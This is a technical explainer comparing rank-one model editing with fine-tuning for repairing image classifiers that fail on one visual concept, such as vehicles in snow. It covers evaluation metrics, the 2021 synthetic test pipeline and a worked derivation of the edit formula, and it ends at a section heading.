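# Repairing a Vision Model's Failures on One Concept: Model Editing Compared with Fine-Tuning

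## When a classifier fails on one visual concept

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. Training repeatedly adjusts those weights until the outputs agree with the labels on a large collection of pictures. ImageNet is one of the standard collections, and its usual version has 1,000 classes, including dog breeds, kitchen utensils and vehicles.

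A classifier can be accurate on average and still fail systematically. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*, studied one such failure in VGG16, a widely used network, trained on ImageNet. They collected photographs of vehicles and road objects in snow from Flickr. VGG16 labelled a motor scooter "snowmobile", a car wheel and a traffic light "snowplow", and a racing car "amphibian", ImageNet's name for an amphibious vehicle.

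The likely cause is that most cars in the training pictures stand on roads. A network can lower its training error by treating road as evidence for "car", so it has less evidence for the car when snow covers the road. It can also treat snow as evidence for another class. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (Kim and Do, 2025) still uses this failure as its opening example, citing earlier work. In that example, vehicles in snow are scarce in the training data, so a classifier learns to treat any vehicle in snow as a snowplow and mislabels buses.

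### Concepts and classes

A class is one of the labels a classifier can assign. A concept is a visual element, such as road, snow, grass or a wheel, that can appear in images of many classes. A class and a concept sometimes share a name. For example, ImageNet has a class "car wheel", but wheels also appear in its images of scooters, fire engines and school buses.

One concept can cause errors in many classes because the network uses the same internal features to score every class. If snow produces features that count towards "snowplow", they do so in any picture with enough snow, whether it shows a bus or a scooter. Some classes are affected more than others because they depend more on their surroundings. Santurkar and colleagues ask whether a network retrained on cars with wooden wheels will also recognise scooters and trucks with wooden wheels. It should if the retraining repairs the concept,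 but it might not if only the class "car" is repaired.

A classifier can fail on a concept that appears in an unfamiliar form, like snow on a road, but a concept can also mislead it just by being present. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, can classify an image by picking the best match from a list of class names the user writes. A piece of paper with "iPod" written on it, stuck to a teapot, is enough to make CLIP return "iPod". *From What to How* (2025), a study of CLIP's internal components, found over 220 failure cases of four kinds, including text inside images and misleading visual correlations. Compared with linear classifiers, CLIP resisted misleading correlations better but handled text in images much worse. The other two kinds, ambiguous names such as "crane" and compound names such as "Egyptian cat", come from the wording of the labels, so repairing a visual concept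 would not obviously help with them.

A drop in accuracy on snowy pictures does not by itself prove that snow caused it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) makes this point about CLIP and image backgrounds. On a dataset that sorted pictures into easy and hard groups, most of the failures were confusions between similar classes and had little to do with the background. A cleaner test changes only the concept in a picture. An exemplar, which pairs an ordinary image with one in which the concept is altered, can be used for this.

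### From pixels to a label

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer typically multiplies its input by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinear step, the chain would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication plus constants.

Each convolutional layer in a network such as VGG16 outputs a stack of grids, called feature maps, that preserve the layout of the image. Each map records how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each location. The layer slides the same small block of weights across the whole image, so changing those weights affects how the network processes snow anywhere in an image, whether the image shows a bus or a scooter.

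The numbers at one location across all the feature maps form a feature vector. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) give the example of a layer with 512 input maps, 256 output maps and weights that cover a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, or about 1.2 million weights in total. They call the 512-number vector that enters the layer at one location a key, and the layer's output for that vector a value. The value in this example has 2,304 numbers because one input location contributes to a 3 × 3 patch in each of the 256 output maps.

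The last layer turns the final features into one number per class, the logit. The class with the highest logit becomes the label. A formula known as the softmax converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p*(class *c*) = exp(*z*_c) / Σ_j exp(*z*_j)

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a school bus in snow gets a logit of 3 for "snowplow", 2 for "school bus" and 0 for "ambulance" (invented numbers, with the other 997 classes left out). The softmax gives "snowplow" 71% and "school bus" 26%. Now suppose a repair removes the 2 points that the snow had added to the "snowplow" logit. "School bus" rises to 67%, although its own logit has not moved and nobody has taught the network anything about buses. The same arithmetic works in the other direction: a repair that raises one class's logit everywhere takes probability from all the others.

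ResNets, the other family of networks in the 2021 comparison, are convolutional networks with residual connections. Each block computes a function *F* of its input *x*, then adds *x* back and passes on *x* + *F*(*x*). In *Editable Neural Networks*, an early paper on correcting single mistakes, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) divide ResNet-18 into a first convolutional layer, four chains of such blocks and a final linear layer that produces the logits. Residual connections complicate a repair because changing the weights inside *F* does not change *x*, so some of the original signal for snow still reaches the later layers.

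Many newer classifiers are vision transformers. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, describe the usual design. The network cuts the picture into patches of equal size, turns each patch into a vector and adds one extra vector, the class token, which will stand for the image as a whole. A series of blocks then processes these vectors. Each block has an attention layer, in which every vector takes in information from the others, and a feed-forward part, which processes each vector separately:

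FFN(*z*) = GELU(*zW* + *b*)*W*′ + *b*′

Here *W* and *W*′ are weight matrices, *b* and *b*′ are constants, and GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. A final linear layer turns the extracted features into class probabilities. Most editing methods for transformers change the feed-forward weights, which map vectors to vectors much as the convolutional layer above maps keys to values.

### Two ways to repair it

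Both repairs compared here start from the trained network and need only a few images. Adding snowy pictures to the training set and training from scratch takes a lot of computation. A lookup table could override the network on known mistakes, but Sinitsin and colleagues point out that it would not carry over even to a different view of the same object.

Fine-tuning continues the training on new labelled examples. For the snow case, an engineer takes a picture of a police van on snow with the label "police van", computes how each weight affects the probability of that label, and moves the weights a little in the direction that raises it. Local fine-tuning trains one layer in this way; global fine-tuning trains that layer and every layer after it. Fine-tuning is convenient because the engineer does not need to know what went wrong, but the label specifies only the right answer, not which part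 of the picture should produce it. The network might learn to treat snow as a familiar kind of ground or as a sign of police vans, and the training loss would fall either way. *Editing a Classifier*, a blog post on the 2021 work, adds that training examples produced the unwanted correlation in the first place.

A one-layer edit specifies how the network should represent a concept. The engineer marks the road in a picture of a police van, then makes a copy with snow texture in place of the road. The keys are the copy's feature vectors for snow just before a chosen layer, and the values are the original picture's feature vectors for road just after that layer. Without using any class label, the engineer computes a change to the layer's weights that maps the snow keys to the road values, so that later layers process the snow roughly as they would process a road. The change is a rank-one update,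 which responds to only one input direction and so disturbs other concepts less.

Yang and colleagues object that the edit requires someone to know which concept is at fault, where it lies in the image and which familiar concept should replace it, and that this information is often missing in practice. The edit also assumes that the network already has a suitable response to copy. VGG16 has one for snow on a road because it handles ordinary roads well. If a network had never learned to recognise an object in any setting, it would have no suitable response to copy.

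### What counts as a successful repair

Researchers judge repairs by three criteria. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, *f*(*x*; θ) is the network's label for image *x* with the original weights θ, and θ′ are the weights after the repair. Reliability means that the repair corrects the label of the image used to make it, so that *f*(*x*; θ′) = *y*, where *y* is the correct label. Generalization means that the repair also corrects the labels of related images that were not used to make it. Locality means that the network's output stays the same on unrelated images, so that *f*(*x*; θ′) = *f*(*x*; θ), even if that output was wrong.

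A repair can do perfectly on one criterion and badly on another. *X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) corrects vision transformers that classify medical images. One task, grading liver fibrosis, had eight errors to fix and 141 test images. Fine-tuning fixed all eight errors but reduced accuracy on the test images by 56.74 percentage points. The 2024 method of Yang and colleagues, which fine-tunes only selected weights, did not reduce accuracy but fixed only one error. The paper's own editing method fixed all eight and reduced accuracy by 4.25 points. This is an extreme case on a small test set. On 3,421 images of blood cells, the same fine-tuning reduced accuracy by less than one point. The study also doesn't measure whether the repairs generalize, because it counts fixes only on the images used to make them.

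Locality can be measured in several ways, which can give different results. Sinitsin and colleagues define it by the share of control images whose label changes. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), a paper on language models, compares the full probability distributions before and after the edit, which also detects changes in confidence that don't change the label. A fall in overall accuracy is the least sensitive measure. If a repair breaks ten predictions and corrects ten others, accuracy stays the same even though twenty labels have changed.

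Generalization depends on which images count as related. Yang and colleagues count images as related if they are semantically similar, for instance if they belong to the same category. When a model fails on a concept, the relevant images are all those that contain the concept, whatever their class, so it helps to sort the test images by whether they contain it.

| Group of test images | Example in the snow case | What a good repair does |
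|---|---|---|
| Target class, from which the exemplars come | Police vans on snow | Corrects errors on new pictures too |
| Other classes with the concept | School buses and scooters on snow; skis | Corrects the errors that snow caused and keeps the correct labels |
| Classes without the concept | Teapots indoors | Changes nothing |

The hardest requirement is preserving correct predictions for other classes that appear with the concept. Snow misleads the network about a school bus, but it is legitimate evidence for "ski" or for a real snowplow. An edit that makes the network treat all snow as road could correct its prediction for the bus but make it misclassify the ski. That error would be a side effect, a change of prediction on images that the repair was not meant to affect. Santurkar and colleagues raised this worry about their own snow edit and checked for it. Their main test was also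 demanding because the exemplar showed a police van and the test photographs came from seven other classes, so any improvement had to come from generalization across classes.

### Where one-layer editing came from

The technique began with image generators. Bau and colleagues wanted to change a rule inside a generator so that every picture it made afterward would follow the new rule. They edited one generator to grow trees out of church towers and another to put hats on horses. When announcing the work, Bau (2020) compared his earlier tool for altering single images to editing a database record, and the new method to editing the program's logic.

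Bau and colleagues first had to deal with overfitting. If all the weights could change, a generator could reproduce the look of a few new examples without learning a general rule. They therefore changed the weights of only one layer, and compared features at that layer's output instead of comparing finished images, as the standard approach does. They also restricted the change to a single direction, which let them work from one example. Their method treats a layer as an associative memory, a table that returns a stored value when it receives a key. The project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, credits this idea to Teuvo Kohonen and James A. Anderson, who described it independently.

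A generator lets the user copy a hat from one picture and paste it onto a horse in another. A classifier doesn't output pictures, so Santurkar and colleagues, including Bau, took the keys and values from an exemplar pair instead. They tested the method on VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on ImageNet and on Places-365, a collection of scenes, and on a ResNet version of CLIP. In each setting, they compared it with fine-tuning on the same data.

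Rank-one edits of classifiers are still in use. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, apply them to faults including hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in the training data. The case against fine-tuning looks less settled than it did in 2021. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes fine-tuning's reputation as a weak baseline to flawed implementations in earlier studies, and reports that a corrected version, confined to well-chosen weights, beat the leading editing methods. Those experiments used language models, so they do not show whether similar care would have narrowed the gap on VGG and ResNet classifiers.

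## Preparing the examples and the tests

Either repair needs only a few images, but testing it takes many more. Besides the exemplars, the engineer needs test images for the target class, for other classes with the concept, and for classes without it. Each group also needs separate validation images for choosing the repair's settings, such as the layer and the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment). If the engineer uses the same images to choose the settings and to measure the result, the repair will look better than it is, because the engineer will have picked settings that happen to suit those images.

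### Exemplars and masks

The two pictures in an exemplar should differ only in the concept. If one photograph shows a van on asphalt and the other shows a different van on snow, the vehicle, light and camera angle also differ, and an edit that maps one picture to the other could include those differences. For their large-scale tests, Santurkar and colleagues therefore changed only the concept in a copy of the same photograph.

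A mask marks the pixels that belong to the concept. When the engineer makes the altered copy, the mask confines the new texture to the road. The one-layer edit can also use the mask to take keys and values only from locations that show the road, but the engineer must first shrink the mask to the grid of the chosen layer. In the last convolutional layers of VGG16, a 224 × 224 pixel picture has become a 14 × 14 grid, so each location stands for a 16 × 16 pixel block and the outline of the road becomes coarse. Using the mask in the edit is optional. Santurkar and colleagues tested the edit with and without it, and left it out for their real photographs of vehicles in snow and of objects with the word "iPod" stuck to them.

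The edit also relies on a statistical summary of the keys that normally reach the layer. Santurkar and colleagues computed theirs from the entire test set, without using labels. An engineer who wants to keep the test data entirely out of the repair could compute the summary from training images instead.

A real photograph of a failure may need a control as well. For the "iPod" tests, Santurkar and colleagues photographed six household objects on their own, with the handwritten word attached, and with blank paper attached. CLIP still recognised the objects with the blank paper, so the writing, not the paper, caused the errors.

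### The 2021 test pipeline

It is hard to collect many real failures. Santurkar and colleagues found about 20 suitable snow photographs for each of most of their seven classes, but only nine for traffic lights, so the result for one photograph changes that class's accuracy by 11 percentage points. To test repairs on a larger scale, they created failures by modifying the standard test images of ImageNet and Places-365, which the classifiers had not seen in training.

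The pipeline starts with two segmentation models, which assign a concept to each pixel. One was trained on MS-COCO, a collection of images with outlined objects, and could detect 182 concepts. The other was trained on LVIS, a similar collection, and could detect 1,230. A pixel counted as part of a concept if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.80 (COCO) or 0.15 (LVIS). The researchers chose these thresholds by looking at the results. A concept counted as present if it filled at least 100 pixels, about 0.2% of an ImageNet picture. The models sometimes mislabel pixels, so some of the test images probably have the new texture in the wrong place.

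A style-transfer network then repaints the marked region with the texture of a reference picture, so that a road looks like gravel or a wheel looks like wood. Santurkar and colleagues chose 14 styles, with three reference pictures each, and used eight of the styles to test repairs: black and white, floral, fall colors, furry, graffiti, gravel, snow and wooden.

Style transfer changes color and texture but largely keeps the shape. For example, a road restyled to look snowy still has visible kerbs, which real snow would bury. More recent studies generate whole test images from text descriptions. Yang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion for part of their benchmark. *ReasonEdit* (2026), which edits models that answer questions about pictures, used two generators and took two images per caption from each, so that the result would depend less on the choice of generator. Such images can show a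 concept in a new shape as well as a new texture. But a generated image has no matching ordinary image that differs only in the concept, so it is more useful for testing a repair than for making one.

Santurkar and colleagues kept a concept for testing only if altering it affected at least three classes, if it appeared in at least 20% of the test images of each of those classes, and if accuracy on those images fell by at least 15%. This filter favours concepts that the classifier depends on heavily, so the 2021 results are better evidence about repairing serious failures than mild ones.

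The researchers also checked the surviving concept-class pairs by hand and removed those in which the concept was essential to the label. If style transfer covers every dog in graffiti, even a person may be unable to tell a terrier from a poodle. A repair would also have no sensible goal, because teaching the network to treat a graffiti-covered dog as a terrier should not help it with poodles and could well make it worse at them. For the same reason, they removed the concept "person" from clothing classes such as "suit", where the person and the garment overlap in the picture. The remaining concepts are mostly context and parts of objects. The tests don't cover other kinds of problem, such as a classifier failing to recognise dogs in winter coats.

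For each remaining combination of concept and style, such as wheels and wood, the exemplars come from one class, the target class. The main comparisons used three or ten exemplars. Santurkar and colleagues made them with one of three wooden textures, chosen at random, and held out the other two for testing. They put 30% of the remaining images that contain the concept into a validation set, with the same texture as the exemplars, and 70% into a test set. This gives four test results: the target class and the other classes with the concept, each with the exemplars' texture and with the held-out ones. The held-out textures test whether a repair works for wooden wheels more generally or only for the texture in the exemplars.

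Some of these sets can be very small. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so a class that barely passes the 20% filter has ten images containing the concept. Three such classes have 30, which gives about nine for validation and 21 for testing, and fewer once the exemplars are removed.

Santurkar and colleagues published the masks, the textures and the script that applies them. The script also accepts custom textures, so an engineer can build a similar test for a different failure.

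### Counting corrected errors

The main measure in the 2021 comparison is the share of errors that a repair corrects:

errors corrected = (*N*_pre − *N*_post) / *N*_pre

*N*_pre is the number of altered images in a group that the network misclassifies before the repair, and *N*_post is the number it misclassifies afterwards. Suppose a network misclassifies 40 pictures of scooters and trucks with wooden wheels. If 28 errors remain after the repair, the result is (40 − 28) / 40, or 30%. If the errors rise to 46, the result is (40 − 46) / 40, or −15%.

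The formula compares total errors, so it doesn't show how many errors the repair corrected and how many new ones it introduced. A fall from 40 errors to 28 could mean that the repair corrected 12 and introduced none, or that it corrected 20 and introduced eight. Santurkar and colleagues average the percentages over combinations of concept and style, which gives each combination the same weight however many errors it started with. If one repair reduces two errors to one and another leaves 100 errors unchanged, the average reduction is 25%, although the repairs have corrected only one of the 102 errors.

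Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, a study in which language models edit the weights of image classifiers, use a net score instead:

net score = success − side effect

When the task is to correct errors, success is the share of the targeted errors that the edit fixes. The side effect is the share of originally correct images outside the targeted group that become wrong. Suppose the repair that fixed 20 of the 40 errors and broke eight other pictures of wooden wheels also broke 5% of the correct predictions elsewhere. Its success is 0.50, its side effect 0.05 and its net score 0.45. The formula for errors corrected gives 30% because it subtracts the eight broken pictures within the group but not the damage outside it. The net score subtracts only the damage outside the group.

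The subtraction also gives equal weight to a percentage point of each share, though the groups can differ greatly in size. The VGG16 of the 2021 study correctly classified 36,850 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images (73.7%). If an edit broke 5% of those, it would cause about 1,840 new errors against 20 corrections, and the net score would still be 0.45. In one of Ropinski and Kranz's settings, the edits averaged a net score of 0.80 while lowering test accuracy by 6.6 points. An engineer would do better to look at success and side effect separately, along with the number of images each is based on.

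### What a quarter of a point allows

The formula for errors corrected ignores damage elsewhere, so in their main comparisons Santurkar and colleagues considered only settings that lowered overall accuracy on ordinary test images by no more than 0.25 percentage points. They also plotted errors corrected against accuracy for the full range of settings, so readers can see how many errors would be corrected if they accepted a different loss.

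A quarter of a point is a looser limit than it sounds. The 50,000 ImageNet images used for testing (officially the validation set, though researchers commonly test on it) include 50 for each of the 1,000 classes, so the limit allows a net loss of 125 correct predictions. VGG16 gets about 37 of the 50 right in an average class, so a repair could lose every correct prediction in three average classes and still pass. It could also break 625 correct predictions if it corrected 500 others.

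Damage sometimes concentrates in one class. When Sinitsin and colleagues edited a ResNet-18 that sorted small pictures into ten classes, most of the lost accuracy fell on the class to which the edited picture belonged. Their edits assigned random labels, most of them wrong, which may have made this worse. But in the "iPod" tests the labels were right, and global fine-tuning still reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures of iPods far more than accuracy overall. Losing one class out of 1,000 would barely change the average, so a test should report accuracy for each class, or at least for the classes that lost most. With 50 images per class, a two-point drop amounts to one picture and means little, but a 20-point drop is a good reason to look at the pictures.

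Accuracy per class is still a net figure, so newly correct predictions can offset newly wrong ones. To see what a repair disturbed, the engineer has to compare predictions before and after it, image by image. Recent studies differ in whether they do this. *Let's Split Up* (2026), on video classifiers, divides accuracy after the edit by accuracy before it, on the classes that the edit should leave alone. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) uses one minus the flip rate, which is the share of previously correct answers that become wrong. *ReasonEdit* defines locality as the share of predictions on unrelated images that stay the same, but its evaluation amounts to checking whether originally correct answers stay correct.

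Suppose the network correctly classifies 800 of a test's 1,000 unrelated images. A repair makes 30 of those predictions wrong, corrects 30 errors and changes one wrong label to another on 40 more images.

| Measure of locality | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after, divided by accuracy before (*Let's Split Up*) | 800 / 800 | 100% |
| Correct answers that stay correct (*Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*; *ReasonEdit*) | 770 / 800 | 96.25% |
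| Predictions that stay the same, right or wrong (the definition of Sinitsin and colleagues) | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |

The same repair looks harmless by the measure in the top row and rather intrusive by the one in the bottom row. Sinitsin and colleagues define locality as the bottom row does, but their main results report the change in overall error, which here would be zero. The 40 swaps between wrong labels don't affect accuracy, but they matter because they show that the repair changes predictions on unrelated images, and because some wrong answers are more harmful than others. For example, mistaking a traffic light for a street sign may be less dangerous than mistaking it for a lamp.

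### Choosing the settings

Both repairs have hyperparameters, settings that the engineer fixes before the calculation starts. For each combination of concept and style, Santurkar and colleagues tried five pairs of learning rate and number of steps at each of four layers of VGG16, which makes 20 candidates for each method. A single run took little more than a minute, so the search was quick. They chose the candidate that corrected the largest share of errors on the validation images while staying within the accuracy limit, then measured its performance on the test images.

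If every candidate exceeded the limit, the network stayed unchanged and the method scored 0% for that combination, the same as a repair that stayed within the limit but corrected no errors. An average near zero could therefore mean that a method is weak, or that it is strong but too damaging to use.

Santurkar and colleagues checked the accuracy limit on the ordinary test set, not on separate validation images, so the small loss of accuracy in their main results is a condition they imposed rather than a finding. With 20 candidates and 50,000 images, luck in the selection can't have mattered much.

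The validation images for the altered concept are a bigger concern, because they included other classes with the concept. A candidate could be selected for correcting scooters and trucks even if another improved the target class more. An engineer with only three exemplars of a police van can't select candidates this way. Several may correct all three pictures, and the engineer couldn't tell which had learned about snow rather than just about those vans. The 2021 scores thus show what each method can do with well-chosen settings. Both methods had this help, so the comparison did not favour either by design, but the gap between them might differ if both had to rely on the target class alone.

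An engineer who has ordinary labelled pictures of other classes can get around the problem by altering them with the same pipeline. Santurkar and colleagues did something close to this when they had too few real photographs to set any aside for validation, choosing settings that had performed consistently well on the synthetic tests. They report that tuning directly on the photographs would have given similar results. The approach depends on how well a change of texture imitates the real failure, and snow on a road is a favourable case.

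Validation images for classes without the concept are easier to find because they don't need correct labels, and the network's predictions before the repair can serve as the labels to preserve. Ropinski and Kranz supply 64 such images with each edit request, which is enough to catch severe damage but not much more. A repair that changed 1% of all predictions would leave the predictions for all 64 unchanged about half the time.

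## How a one-layer edit works

### A layer as a memory

A one-layer edit changes the layer's weight matrix *W*, an associative memory that turns a key *k* into the value *v* = *Wk*. Changing only the value for snow is difficult because all entries in this memory share the same weights, so changing one usually disturbs others.

In the simplest memory of this kind, every key has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the other keys. Bau and colleagues build it by multiplying each value by its own key and adding up the results:

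*W* = Σ_i *v*_i *k*_iᵀ

The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column times a row is a matrix. The dot product of two perpendicular keys is zero, so when the matrix is multiplied by a stored key, every term except that key's own becomes zero and the result is the right value. An engineer could add a new entry in the same way without affecting the old ones, as long as the new key was perpendicular to all the old keys.

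The keys in a real layer can't all be perpendicular. Keys of 512 numbers allow at most 512 perpendicular directions, but ImageNet's 50,000 test images produce 9.8 million keys at a layer with a 14 × 14 grid. Kohonen handled overlapping keys by accepting some error and choosing the weights that minimise the total squared error over all the stored pairs.

Gradient training sets a classifier's weights to produce correct labels, not to store key-value pairs. A layer can still be treated as a memory if each value is defined as whatever the layer currently returns for a key. By that definition the layer already recalls every entry perfectly, and an edit has to change one entry while keeping the rest nearly unchanged.

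This account is less exact for a convolutional layer because neighbouring values overlap. With 3 × 3 weights, the output at one location sums contributions from nine keys. Bau and colleagues checked how much this matters in image generators by rendering small patches of features without their surroundings. In the layers they considered suitable for editing, a patch usually showed the same object as it did in the full picture. Classifiers don't render pictures, so this check has no direct equivalent for them.

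### Where the key and the value come from

The new key, *k*∗, is the chosen layer's input at a snowy location in the altered picture. The new value, *v*∗, is the layer's output at the same location in the ordinary picture. The engineer can match them by location because each grid square covers the same patch of ground in both pictures.

As Santurkar and colleagues point out, the edit needs no class label. It would be the same even if the network had mistaken the police van for an ambulance in the ordinary picture. The edit also doesn't directly change any class's score. The prediction changes only if the later layers, which now receive road-like features for the snow, give "snowplow" a low enough score.

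### The smallest change that stores the new value

Many different weight changes would map *k*∗ to *v*∗. The edit uses the one that disturbs the layer's other outputs least. Let *W*′ be the new weights, Δ*W* = *W*′ − *W* the change, and *k*_1, *k*_2 and so on the keys that the layer receives from ordinary images. The task is to minimise

Σ_i ‖Δ*W* *k*_i‖², subject to *W*′*k*∗ = *v*∗

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of a vector's entries. The sum measures how far the layer's outputs for ordinary keys move. To calculate it, the engineer doesn't need to keep millions of keys, only the matrix

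*C* = Σ_i *k*_i *k*_iᵀ

Each diagonal entry of *C* is large if the corresponding feature is often strong in ordinary images. The other entries record which features tend to be strong together.

For a purely linear layer and a single key, the problem has an exact solution. Setting the derivative to zero under the constraint gives Δ*W* *C* = Λ*k*∗ᵀ, where Λ is a column of unknown numbers, one for each number in the value. Multiplying both sides by *C*⁻¹, the inverse of *C*, gives

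Δ*W* = Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ

This is a column times a row, so it is a rank-one update. The row, *C*⁻¹*k*∗, determines which inputs trigger the change, and the column, Λ, determines what the change adds to the output. Bau and colleagues note that the row depends only on the ordinary keys and the new key. The same inputs will therefore trigger the change whether the engineer wants snow to resemble road or grass.

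The constraint then fixes Λ. The update has to turn the current output, *Wk*∗, into *v*∗, so Λ(*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗) = *v*∗ − *Wk*∗. The expression in brackets is a single number, and dividing by it gives the full formula:

Δ*W* = (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗)(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ / (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗)

Multiplying *C* by a constant doesn't affect the result, because *C*⁻¹ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The engineer can therefore use the average over the ordinary keys instead of the sum.

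### A worked example

Suppose keys and values have two numbers each. The first feature responds to pale surfaces and the second to grainy ones, and snow is both, so *k*∗ = (1, 1). Let *W* be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, so the layer returns (1, 1) for snow. Its value for road in the ordinary picture is *v*∗ = (2, 1), so the edit has to add (1, 0) to the output for snow.

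Suppose also that the ordinary images contain four keys (1, 0), pale and smooth, for every key (0, 1), dark and grainy. Then *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives

*C*⁻¹*k*∗ = (0.25, 1)

*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗ = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25

Δ*W* = (1, 0)ᵀ(0.25, 1) / 1.25 = (1, 0)ᵀ(0.2, 0.8)

The last line is a column times a row, and it adds 0.2 and 0.8 to the top row of *W*. If the engineer ignored the ordinary keys and used the identity matrix in place of *C*, the update would be (1, 0)ᵀ(0.5, 0.5). Both updates give the right output for snow, but they change the outputs for other keys by different amounts.

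| Key | Output before | Output after, using *C* | Output after, without *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Common key (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.2, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| Rare key (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

With *C*, the edit shifts the output by 0.2 for the common key and 0.8 for the rare key, instead of 0.5 for both. Over the five ordinary keys, the squared shifts add up to 4 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.8 with *C*, compared with 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 without it.

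### What *C* protects and what it exposes

The same arithmetic works for any other key *k*. The edit shifts the layer's output for *k* by a multiple of the change it makes for snow, and that multiple is

*s*(*k*) = (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗)

The shift is 1 for the snow key, 0.2 for the common key and 0.8 for the rare one. A dark, very grainy surface with the key (0, 2) would shift by 1.6, more than the snow that the edit was meant to change.

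The success of a one-layer edit depends largely on this multiple. For the repair to generalize, *s*(*k*) should be close to 1 for snow under school buses and scooters in photographs not used in the edit. For the repair to be local, it should be close to 0 for everything else. Both depend on how the network represents these things at the chosen layer, and a one-layer edit can't change that.

*C* limits how much the edit changes the layer's output for common keys. If the ordinary images had 99 pale, smooth keys for every dark, grainy one, the row in the update would be (0.01, 0.99), and the output for the common key would barely change. The edit would then depend almost entirely on snow's grain, the feature that distinguishes it from ordinary surfaces. That is useful if grain is a reliable sign of snow. But the exemplars have artificial snow, and style transfer may leave traces that are rare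 in ordinary photographs. An edit that relied on such a trace would work on other synthetic pictures but much less well on real snow.

*C* gives little protection to rare features that resemble the new key, because it records how often features occur rather than how much they matter. A feature found in only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes adds little to *C*, even if the network can't recognise that class without it. *C* also contains no information about classes, so it can't protect pictures of skis if the snow in them produces the same key as the snow under a van. The protection may also be weaker for unfamiliar concepts. Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that it fails for any part of the new key outside the span of the keys used to compute *C*.

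Some edits are cheaper than others. For a linear layer, the total squared shift over the ordinary keys is

‖*v*∗ − *Wk*∗‖² / (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗)

The numerator is the size of the change the engineer asks for, and the denominator is larger for unusual keys. In the example, adding (1, 0) to the output for snow causes a disturbance of 0.8. Making the same change for the common key would cause a disturbance of 4, because the outputs for four of the five ordinary keys would change by the full amount. Teaching a network to treat a strange texture as road should therefore disturb it less, on average, than changing its response to something common.

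### Editing a real network

The exact formula doesn't cover a real repair, for which the snow may fill dozens of grid locations, each with a slightly different key. A rank-one update can't give all of them exactly the right value, so Santurkar and colleagues look for the best compromise. They choose Λ to minimise

Σ_(i,j)∈S ‖*v*∗_ij − *f*(*k*∗_ij; *W*′)‖, subject to *W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*d*)ᵀ

*S* is the set of grid locations that show the concept. At location (*i*, *j*), *k*∗_ij is the key from the altered picture and *v*∗_ij is the value from the ordinary one. The function *f* is the layer's full operation, including any non-linear steps. *W*, *W*′, Λ and *C* have the same meaning as before. The only new element is *d*, the direction that best summarises the snow keys (their top eigenvector), which replaces the single key *k*∗. With several exemplars, *S* includes the relevant locations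 from all of them.

This leaves few numbers to adjust. Bau and colleagues give the example of a layer with 1.2 million weights, for which Λ has only 2,304 numbers.

Using several pictures to find *d* can help. When Bau and colleagues edited a generator so that church domes became trees, the edit changed 49% of the dome pixels when *d* came from several images and 40% when it came from one. Other edits needed more than one direction, with ten to turn domes into spires and three to remove people's glasses. Those updates have rank ten and rank three, and Λ has one column for each direction.

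#### Non-linear layers

Santurkar and colleagues count a convolution, the normalization that follows it and the ReLU as one layer, and change only the convolution's weights. Because the values come from after the ReLU, no formula gives Λ directly, so they search for it with Adam, a standard gradient method that adapts the step size for each weight. Their five combinations of settings range from a learning rate of 10⁻³ with 10,000 steps to 10⁻⁷ with 80,000. The ReLU can also block part of an edit. If one of the layer's output features is well below zero before the ReLU at every location in *S*, a small change in the weights leaves its output at zero, so the gradient provides no information about how to raise it.

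Bau and colleagues ran the search in their generators in two ways. One adjusts Λ directly. The other lets Adam change all the layer's weights, but every ten steps, and once more at the end, it projects the accumulated change back onto the permitted direction and discards the rest. This second search used a learning rate of 0.05 and 2,001 steps. In the trees edit, adjusting Λ directly changed more of the dome pixels (59% against 49%), but it also disturbed the rest of the picture about four times as much, by a standard measure of visible difference. Both searches end with a change in the same permitted direction, so the difference presumably comes from the optimiser's route. Yang and colleagues also project every ten steps in their 2026 edits of classifiers.

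#### Residual connections

A residual block outputs *x* + *F*(*x*), so an edit to *F* that doesn't account for *x* can make the output worse. Suppose one number in the output is 3 for road, with 1 from *x* and 2 from *F*(*x*), and 4 for snow, all from *x*. If the engineer edits the layers inside *F* to return 2 for snow, as they do for road, the total for snow becomes 6, which is further from 3 than the original 4.

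Santurkar and colleagues avoid this by editing only the last convolution in a block and treating the addition as part of that layer. The target is then the block's full output, 3, and the search can reach the required value of −1 for *F*(*x*). *F*(*x*) can be negative because a standard ResNet applies the block's final ReLU after the addition.

### Testing the rank-one restriction and the mask

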